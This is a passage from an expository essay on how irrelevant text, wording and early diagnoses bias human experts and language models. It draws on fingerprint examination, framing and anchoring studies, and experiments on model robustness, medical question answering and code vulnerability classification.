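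Some information is harder to classify than a confession. Suppose last night's upgrade also changed the database's settings, so that it now logs a query as slow only after ten seconds instead of one. A log with few slow queries is then weaker evidence against a slow database. The record of the upgrade is task-relevant because nobody can read the log correctly without knowing about the new setting. But the reader also learns from it what changed last, which is what made the engineer suspect the upgrade.

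Kaye asks what a laboratory should do with relevant information that adds little to the analysis but carries a serious risk of bias, and notes that the Commission expressed no view. In the payments case, the team could tell the model that the threshold is now ten seconds, which affects how the logs should be read, without mentioning when or why it changed. Useful information can't always be separated so cleanly from biasing information, as the FBI's examiners found with Mayfield's own print.

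Relevance also depends on whose task it is. An examiner making a fresh comparison did not need the Spanish negative result, because it was another laboratory's opinion. The FBI Laboratory's managers did need it, because it was a reason to order that comparison. The Inspector General thought they should have found out the basis for the Spanish result and given the prints to someone who had not yet committed to an answer. An incident team could handle a disputed diagnosis the same way. The dispute would prompt a second investigation, but the second investigator would not need to know the first one's conclusion.

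### Irrelevant text in front of a question

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that language models became much worse at solving them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight newer models and found that overall accuracy usually changed little, but the chance of a correct answer changed a great deal for some individual questions.

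The researchers used irrelevant text with as little meaning as possible. A program generated pseudo-words of three to eight random letters and discarded any that were common English words. The researchers built ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, while Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA have open-ended questions. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts. The models used no reasoning before answering, or as little as their settings allowed.

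For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. The change in overall accuracy is the average of these values. Instability is the average of their sizes, with the signs removed:

instability = ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ| ) / n

If a model's success rate falls by 40 points on one question and rises by 40 on another, its overall accuracy stays the same but its instability is 40 points. The third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in success rate on the 10% of questions where it fell the most.

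A model's answers to the same question vary a little between runs, and choosing the worst tenth afterwards makes that variation look like harm caused by the text. Zhang and colleagues estimated how large both measures would be if the text had no effect, and subtracted those estimates. They describe this as a correction for noise, not an unbiased estimate of the effect. The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro, with accuracy in per cent and the other columns in percentage points.

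| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
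| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by an average of 19.7 points. Gains on other questions offset the loss. On the other benchmarks, overall accuracy sometimes changed too. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from reading nonsense, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

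The affected questions differed from one model to the next. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, so a team can't use one model to predict which incidents will be affected in another. Questions that three other models had flagged as ambiguous changed no more than the rest. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change more, but the inconsistency did not predict whether they would change for better or worse.

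Real incident reports don't contain thousands of random letters, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages and a history of 20 other questions the model had answered. All three produced the effect, and the question history produced the most instability, probably because it most resembled the task. An agent that has investigated several unrelated alerts in the same session has a similar history, although the experiment did not test agents.

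Even ten tokens of nonsense measurably affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This complicates the paired tests that researchers use to measure how mentioning a suspected cause influences a model's answers. If they add "I think last night's database upgrade did this" to a prompt, some answers may change only because the prompt is longer. They could find out how many by also testing a third version with a meaningless sentence of the same length.

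Letting a model reason before answering reduced the problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. A low reasoning setting brought GPT-5.4 almost level with GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high did not reduce either model's worst losses. Diagnosis agents normally write out their reasoning, so the figures in the table probably overstate the effect of irrelevant text on any single step. But an agent takes many steps, and an error at one can mislead the rest of the investigation.

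### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant text may affect a model partly because words in that text become more likely to appear in the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards.

They gave the models short factual questions, such as the colour of a mango's flesh, and put other text before each one. This text was a fact of the same type (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word ("Promotion"). They then compared each model's scores for possible next words with and without the added text. The word from the added text became more likely in all three cases, even when it was a random word.

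The increase was often 10- to 100-fold, but most of these words started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so they rarely became the answer. The effect is more dangerous when the word is already a plausible answer. Llama-3.1-8B confidently completed "Greece is located on the continent of" with Europe. When the prompt first stated that Iraq is in Asia, the model ranked Asia first.

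False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Adding "bananas are green" to the prompt raised the score of "green" more than adding "bananas are white" raised the score of "white". So the effect depends partly on meaning, although it can occur without it. The added text could also be useful. Given only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model suggested "love" and "football", but it suggested Spanish when a sentence about Russia's language was added.

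To find out how the models do this, Niu and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They attached a switch to each head (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024) and trained the switches on example questions. The training rewarded settings that raised the score of the correct answer relative to the distracting word, and penalised switching off more heads than necessary.

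For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads. With all heads on, the model was given the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow and then had to name Nigeria's capital. It ranked the right answer first, Berlin second and Moscow fourth. With the 36 heads off, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the distracting word's average rank was about 1,757 without added context and 38 with it. Switching off the heads moved it back to about 1,290, while the correct answer stayed first throughout.

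With these heads switched off, the model lost little of its ability at arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, so the heads seem to contribute specifically to the effect. But switching them off is not yet a practical remedy, because each type of question involved a different set, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company behind a product. An engineer would have to know what kind of wrong answer to prevent before choosing which heads to switch off.

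If the same mechanism operates in a diagnosis model, each mention of the upgrade in a ticket makes "upgrade" slightly more likely to appear in the diagnosis. This might happen even if the ticket includes a note ruling out the upgrade, but Niu and colleagues did not test denials. Copying cannot explain everything, because the pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues used changed the results even though they had almost no overlap with the questions or answers.

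### Differences between examiners and models

Niu and colleagues state that their term implies no connection with human psychology. The experiments on examiners and on models both keep the evidence the same and change the surrounding material, but similar results can have different causes. The fingerprint experts had to understand the story about Madrid for it to affect them, whereas a meaningless string of letters can change a model's answer.

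The errors also differ in direction. A confession gives an examiner a reason to find a match, so a laboratory that knows what its examiners have heard can predict which way they might lean. Random text makes a model worse on some questions and better on others. In a fault report, a suspected cause resembles the confession because it favours one answer, while a page of unrelated log entries is more like the random text.

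People and models also seem vulnerable in different cases. Dror and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment with students, emotional context affected judgements of unclear fingerprints but had little effect on clear ones. A laboratory could therefore concentrate its precautions on poor prints. Someone preparing an incident report for a model cannot rely on clarity in this way, because that particular model may be unstable even on a question that looks clear to a reader.

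There is therefore reason to remove irrelevant text from a model's input even when it would not mislead a person. But someone has to decide what is irrelevant before anyone knows the cause. In the payments case, the release from three days ago looks as unimportant as the name of the first customer to complain, and a team that trimmed its report too eagerly would remove both.

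## The same facts in different wording

A model should reach the same diagnosis whether a ticket is worded as "10% of payments are failing" or "90% of payments are succeeding". Strictly defined, a framing effect is a change in the diagnosis when the wording changes but the facts stay the same. Adding a suspicion, omitting a symptom or padding the ticket with irrelevant text changes more than the wording, so a different diagnosis may not be a framing effect.

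The original case comes from psychology. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody; 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would; 78% chose D.

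Programmes A and C are identical, as are B and D. A student can reasonably prefer either the certain result or the gamble, but has no reason to prefer the certain result when outcomes are given as survivors and the gamble when they are given as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

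### When the wording is a clue

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. A change of answer counts as an error only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of words. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss minced beef, which a shop can label "75% lean" or "25% fat". A shopper may infer from "75% lean" that most minced beef is less lean, and it is sensible to take that into account. Similarly, "90% of payments are succeeding" may suggest that the service is recovering.

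We can state this condition with Bayes' rule. Let e be the facts, w the wording, and h₁ and h₂ two possible causes:

P(h₁ | e, w) / P(h₂ | e, w) = [ P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) ] · [ P(w | e, h₁) / P(w | e, h₂) ]

The wording should leave the diagnosis unchanged only if the last factor is 1, meaning the speaker would be equally likely to use these words whatever the cause. An engineer's choice between two percentages probably meets this condition, but a patient's wording often doesn't. A patient who calls a broom "the thing for the floor" has the same complaint as one who reports trouble finding words, but has also demonstrated the symptom. A physician who ignored how patients speak would lose evidence, so a model that responds to wording isn't necessarily biased.

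Experiments on models often change the information in a question along with its wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked a positive and a negative version of each question about the treatment. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and two versions of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. Some pairs asked whether the treatment works or does not work, which is close to a pure change of wording. But other pairs said that the patient's doctor expected the treatment to work or to fail, and a doctor's opinion is evidence. Across all the pairs, the two answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement was not caused by framing.

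In a stricter test, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*) asked seven models for advice on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of a prompt might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40% chance of not achieving it. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers differed between the two versions 32.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of pairs switched between yes and no.

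In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 34.2%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about as often as the models contradicted themselves on an identical prompt. Instructing the models to work out the other probability and rely on the underlying numbers reduced it less, to 22.8%. The models were giving advice, not diagnosing faults, but an incident team could try the same remedy with almost no effort by writing in the ticket that 10% of payments are failing and 90% are succeeding.

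### One illness in three voices

Patients rarely describe an illness the way a textbook does. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested whether such differences in wording affect a model's answers. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each in three voices. The clinical voice reads like a physician's notes. In the socioeconomic voice, a patient talks about money and work as well as symptoms. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors.

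A separate auditing model extracted every fact from the original case and checked that each retelling contained it. The researchers regenerated any retelling that failed, and all 3,000 in the final set passed. Three physicians then checked the retellings of 100 cases and found no missing or altered facts.

The researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, several of them from 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly. "Patient voices" is the average of the socioeconomic and cultural voices. The last column shows the effect of a remedy in which the model first rewrites the patient's account in clinical language.

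| Model | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Patient voices after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 66.7 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.2 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking off) | 65.0 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.5 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
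| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 52.2 | 45.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.7 | 57.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.2 | 63.5 | 67.7 |

Every model did worse with the patient voices. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points, which amounts to 26% more wrong answers. Larger models were more accurate overall, but Singh and colleagues detected no relation between a model's size and its drop in accuracy. Mistral-Small-24B, the largest and most accurate model, still dropped almost 12 points. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest benefit from size, and we can't extend the result to the much larger commercial models.

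In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude to his customers, has accused one of black magic, and has trouble with money and finding words. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language early. Singh and colleagues report answers from 11 models, leaving out OpenBioLLM because it often failed to follow the instructions for the remedies. When the case was written in the clinical voice, eight models chose Pick's disease and three chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. When it was written in each of the patient voices, eight chose Lewy body dementia, two chose Pick's disease and one chose Huntington's disease.

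In the cultural voice, the shopkeeper says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read this metaphor as a symptom. But in the socioeconomic voice he says only that he "ain't seeing things", and the 11 models gave the same spread of answers to both versions, so the metaphor can't be the whole explanation.

### Did the retellings keep the facts?

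The audit checked that the retellings kept the original facts, but not whether they added any. Retellings in the two patient voices averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 in the clinical voice. Singh and colleagues later asked three models, including the one that had written the retellings, to look for additions that could affect the diagnosis or treatment. The main checker, which had not written the retellings, found at least one such addition in 86% of the socioeconomic retellings, 79% of the cultural ones and 23% of the clinical ones. An added home remedy or exposure to a substance could change a diagnosis, so many of these pairs do not meet the strict definition of framing.

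The clinical retellings may also have made some questions easier. The original case describes the shopkeeper as rude to his customers and unable to manage his finances. The clinical version calls this "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", which are the terms physicians use for typical signs of Pick's disease. Interpreting his behavior this way is part of the diagnosis, so the model has less left to work out. The clinical version also replaces the original's remark that he was forgetting things with a vaguer reference to cognitive decline. The three checkers were models asked to look for added facts and ignore wording, so they could easily have missed such changes.

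The cultural version differs in another way. The shopkeeper says he felt "such confusion" when he accused his customer, and episodes of confusion are common in Lewy body dementia. He also describes his difficulty with words in long, polished metaphors, so a physician might doubt that he has any. His wording is itself evidence of how well he speaks, and it contradicts a fact the retelling was supposed to preserve, that he has difficulty with words.

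Singh and colleagues looked for other explanations of the lost accuracy. The loss was about the same for long and short retellings, and it did not grow with the number of relevant additions. About half of the patient retellings did not give the patient's age as a number, but this explained only a small part of the loss. In 84 socioeconomic retellings, the generating model had copied the whole original case after the patient's account, so no original fact was missing, yet accuracy still fell by 6.8 points.

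These checks make missing facts an unlikely explanation for most of the loss. They do not isolate the effect of the patient's voice, because every comparison is with the clinical retelling, which may have been easier than the original. The researchers also generated the patient voices at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more varied. They say that isolating the effect would require a neutral paraphrase of the same length, generated at the same temperature, and they describe their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings. The experiment shows that a score on textbook cases can overstate how well a small model handles a patient's own account, but it does not show how much of the difference is due to wording alone.

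### Remedies for the patient voices

Asking the 11 models to reason step by step raised their accuracy by 3.1 points on the clinical voice and 4.0 points on the patient voices, but did not significantly narrow the gap between the voices in any model. Telling the models to ignore how the patient speaks narrowed the average gap by 14%, but only because they did worse on the clinical voice. Both instructions together narrowed it by 22%.

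Having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case worked better. The model left out money worries, emotions and metaphors, then answered from its rewrite without seeing the original account. This cut the average gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points. Part of the gain came from the answering step, which restored the exam's own wording of the question. In the shopkeeper's case, eight models now chose Pick's disease from the cultural account, but only five did from the socioeconomic one.

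The researchers also had the models extract the facts into a fixed form with fields such as symptoms and test results. The gap shrank to 4.9 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the clinical voice (8.1 points) than on the patient voices (3.2 points). Accuracy fell on both because the form lost many of the facts. A team that measured only the gap would have rated the form and the rewrite as equally good.

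The rewrites introduced errors. About a third of those based on patient voices gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off. Some also invented blood pressures, laboratory results or doses. A model that rewrites incident tickets in neutral language could likewise invent a response time, so the diagnostician should still be able to see the original ticket.

### Unchanged code with different introductions

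Experimenters can keep the evidence fixed more cleanly in software, by changing only the text around the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, with eight models that had to classify code as safe or vulnerable to attack. They used 435 vulnerable samples in C and C++ with 435 harmless counterparts, and 2,212 vulnerable samples in Java and Python.

The researchers tested three heuristics, each with a reassuring and an alarming introduction. For the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to their work, the prompt attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. For framing, it said either that recognising safe code prevents needless delays or that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach. For anchoring, it said that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE"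 or "VULNERABLE". The researchers also tried a second wording of each.

The table shows how many more of the vulnerable C and C++ samples each model caught with the alarming introduction than with the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model caught fewer.

| Model | Author | Consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
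| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Only the sentence about consequences moved all eight models in the same direction. Most of its effect came from the reassuring version, which lowered the detection rate by an average of 25.4 points compared with a neutral prompt. The warning about a breach made almost no difference. GPT 5.2 caught fewer flaws when given an explicit "VULNERABLE" label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 12 vulnerabilities under the junior developer's name that it missed under the senior engineer's, and the reverse happened for 15, so the author seems to make little difference to its total.

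By the strict definition, none of these is a pure framing effect. A junior developer may really make more mistakes, and an earlier verdict is evidence. The sentences about consequences mention different costs, and costs should affect a decision. Suppose a reviewer thinks the code is vulnerable with probability p, a false alarm costs F and a missed vulnerability costs M. Flagging the code has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and passing it has an expected cost of pM. The reviewer should therefore flag it when:

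p > F / (F + M)

A prompt that stresses delays suggests a higher F, so a rational reviewer would flag less code. The models may therefore have been responding to an instruction about priorities. A team that wants only an estimate of p should ask for a probability and weigh false alarms against missed faults itself.

Shahriar and colleagues accept that some of this context could be useful, but argue that the models used it badly. Whenever an introduction made a model catch more vulnerable code, the model also flagged more harmless code, by almost exactly the same amount. They reason that a closer inspection would not have produced those false alarms. However, a reviewer who sensibly lowered the threshold for flagging code would also produce both more correct detections and more false alarms. The models were poor at this task to begin with. Between 49% and 55% of the C and C++ samples they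 flagged were vulnerable, compared with the 50% expected from flagging at random.

The models' explanations are better evidence of a problem. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable samples when the code was attributed to a senior engineer, but passed the same samples under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name. It identified the real flaw in only two and part of it in two more. In the other five, it described a flaw that wasn't there.

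## Anchoring on an early diagnosis

The earlier verdict that Shahriar and colleagues attached to a piece of code may act as an anchor, a starting point that can influence later judgement. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes how people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. People usually adjust too little, so different starting values lead to different estimates, an effect the paper calls anchoring.

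Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. People first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than a number set by spinning a wheel of fortune, then moved up or down from that number to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 20 points higher among people who started from 65 than among those who started from 10, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

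People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students couldn't finish in time, so they probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. A diagnosis agent may make a similar mistake if it names a probable cause after two log queries and then adjusts that conclusion as it reads more.

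### Arbitrary numbers and earlier diagnoses

An earlier diagnosis is usually some evidence of the right answer, unlike the number on the wheel. Martínez and Martínez give triage labels, preliminary test results and another clinician's first impression as examples of anchors in medicine, and any of these may be right. A shift toward such an anchor is a bias only to the extent that it goes beyond what the evidence justifies.

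*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (2011) defines anchoring in Bayesian terms, as setting a posterior probability too close to its starting value. This can happen because the starting value is irrelevant or because the person undervalues new evidence against a first impression. The paper's example of an irrelevant starting value is a patient whom physicians send home from the less urgent part of an emergency department but would have admitted from the more urgent part. The patient's placement may still carry some information, since staff usually have a reason for it.

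A simple formula describes insufficient adjustment. Let s be the starting probability of a cause, b the probability that Bayes' rule gives after the new evidence, and r the probability that the diagnostician reports:

r = s + k · (b − s)

If k is 1, the diagnostician has adjusted fully, and if k is 0, the new evidence had no effect. Anchoring means that k is less than 1. In the payments case, the upgrade's probability was 0.43 after the engineer's guess and should have fallen to 0.14 after the logs. A model with a k of 0.5 would lower it only to 0.29. It would give the leak 0.54 instead of 0.71, so it would still name the right cause. The upgrade would still rank first only if k were below about 0.11. Anchoring can therefore distort the probabilities considerably without changing the diagnosis, and a test that records only the model's first choice would not detect it.

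Bayes' rule also gives the same result whichever piece of evidence comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If a model's diagnosis changes when the engineer's suspicion moves from the top of the ticket to the bottom, the weight the model gives the suspicion depends on its position. A model that overrates the suspicion equally in both places has a different problem, such as deference to the engineer. Separating anchoring from confirmation bias requires a further experiment, because someone who looks only for evidence that supports their initial diagnosis will also end up too close to it.

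### Heart failure in the triage note

Congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, often makes patients short of breath. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, often does too, but it needs different treatment. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, asked whether physicians are less likely to look for a clot when a note has already mentioned heart failure.

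The study covered 108,019 emergency visits to 104 hospitals and clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had an existing diagnosis of heart failure and came in short of breath. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded a reason for the visit. In 4,392 visits (4.1%), this reason mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure).

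Ly and colleagues adjusted the results in the table for differences between patients, such as age, medical history and heart rate. They also compared visits to the same physician, so that the results would not simply reflect some physicians ordering more tests than others.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
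| Received a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

About the same share of patients in both groups turned out to have an embolism within 30 days, although physicians had tested a third fewer of the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure. That group should have had fewer embolisms if the mention were a sign that one was unlikely. Ly and colleagues infer that the mention delayed the diagnosis. Every patient had heart failure on record, so the physicians in both groups could have known about it.

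The main difficulty is that the patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure in the notes differed from the others. They had been admitted for heart failure more often in the previous year (0.9 times on average, compared with 0.5), and fewer of them had a fast heartbeat, which can be a sign of an embolism (13.7%, compared with 21.2%). Ly and colleagues adjusted for both, but the records lacked other signs that a physician would notice, such as swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure, or coughing up blood, which suggests a clot. The physicians may have ordered fewer tests because of what they saw in the patient. JournalFeed, a digest for clinicians, makes the same objection about the notes and adds that physicians order some of the tests counted here for other reasons.

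The similar 30-day rates partly answer this objection, but they are based on few cases. Among patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, physicians diagnosed two embolisms during the visit and 43 within 30 days. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower in these patients to 0.36 higher. They could therefore have had about a fifth less risk than the others, which might justify some of the reduction in testing. The 30-day rate is also an imperfect measure of who had a clot at the visit, because some clots may have gone undiagnosed and others may have formed later, for example during a hospital stay.

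Even if a suspected cause influenced the physicians, they may not have learned of it from the note. A patient who tells the nurse that her heart failure is acting up will probably tell the physician too. Ly and colleagues could not separate the note's influence from the patient's. They think that anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnoses, and their figures support this. When the note did not mention heart failure, physicians still diagnosed only 231 of the 1,081 embolisms during the visit.

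### Random numbers and six small models

Adding "heart failure" to a random half of triage notes would show whether the label itself biases diagnosis, but it would be hard to justify with real patients. With a language model, experimenters can assign the anchor freely. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) ran a version of the wheel-of-fortune experiment on six small open models, all from 2024 or earlier.

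Valencia-Clavijo asked the models five questions, each in a three-sentence prompt. In one prompt, the first sentence stated that a spinner had stopped at 10, the second asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 10, and the third asked for a guess. The models got each question with the numbers 10 and 65, then with another pair also 55 apart, such as 15 and 70.

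A single answer from a model would show only which number came out on top. Valencia-Clavijo instead calculated the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. After converting these into probabilities p₀ to p₁₀₀ that add up to 1, he took their average, weighted by probability:

expected answer = 0 · p₀ + 1 · p₁ + … + 100 · p₁₀₀

When Gemma-2B had to estimate the percentage of South American countries, its expected answer was 23.4 after the number 10 and 52.1 after 65, a shift of 28.7 percentage points. For each model, the table gives the average and range of these shifts over the ten pairs of prompts. The last column gives a separate measure of the number's influence.

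| Model | Average shift | Range | Pairs in which the higher number contributed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 9 of 10 |

The expected answer moved towards the higher number in 58 of the 60 pairs. Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, which also had the largest shifts. On the original question about African countries, its expected answer went from 0.1% to 63%. Valencia-Clavijo left that question out of the totals because the models may have read about the famous experiment during training.

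To measure how much the number itself contributed, he divided each prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison, the request for a guess and the number. He then removed the parts in every possible combination. For each answer, the number's contribution β is the average change in log-probability when the number is added to one of the eight combinations S of the other parts:

β = ⅛ · Σ [ log P(answer | S with the number) − log P(answer | S without it) ]

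This average is called a Banzhaf value. For Gemma-2B on the question about South American countries, the average contribution across all answers was 2.45 higher with 65 than with 10, equivalent to multiplying a probability by 11.5. But GPT-Neo-125M's answers usually moved towards the higher number even though that number's average contribution fell.

The average gives equal weight to all 101 answers, which helps explain this disagreement. It measures whether the number makes percentages in general more probable, not whether it moves the answer closer to that number. The significance tests have a similar weakness because they compare average log-probabilities before these are converted into a distribution. By these tests, Llama-2-7B's shift of 53.3 points was not significant, while Phi-2's shift of 1.5 points was. The shifts in the expected answer are therefore better evidence of anchoring.

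A model's confidence also seems to affect how easily it is anchored. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A model that keeps its diagnosis after reading the engineer's suspicion may therefore be confident without being right.

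Even a perfect Bayesian would shift somewhat more at low confidence than at high confidence. Evidence that triples the odds of a cause raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.75, but only from 0.95 to 0.98. A larger shift at low confidence can therefore be reasonable when the anchor is an earlier diagnosis, but not when it is a random number, which should not change the odds at all.

### Tracing an anchor through a model

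Owusu and colleagues also investigated how an irrelevant number affects a model's internal calculations. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024. They gave each of 100 estimation questions nine possible answers, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine mentioned one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs that had the same number of tokens, so length could not explain the result.

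All four models shifted towards the anchor on average. To trace the shift, the researchers needed a single quantity, so they used the difference between the model's scores for two of the answers:

m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor's answer

The anchor lowered m on average in every model. The researchers then used attribution patching to find the connections responsible:

1. They ran the control prompt and the anchored prompt, recording the values that each component of the model passed to later ones.
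2. For each connection between two components, they calculated how much its value differed between the two runs.
3. They multiplied this difference by the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes when the value changes slightly. The product estimates the connection's effect on m without a separate run for each connection.
4. They ranked the connections by the size of this estimate and selected the top ones.
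5. They ran the control prompt again, leaving the selected connections alone but replacing the values everywhere else with those from the anchored run.

If the selected connections carry the anchor's effect, protecting them from the anchor in step 5 should keep m near its control value. The researchers measured this as a fraction:

fraction recovered = [ m(selected protected) − m(none protected) ] / [ m(all protected) − m(none protected) ]

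The best method also averaged the gradient over several points between the two inputs, because the effect of a change isn't always proportional to its size. With this method, protecting the top 5% of connections recovered between 41% and 107% of the difference in m, depending on the model and the anchor. A figure above 100% means m overshot its control value. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen connections recovered almost nothing.

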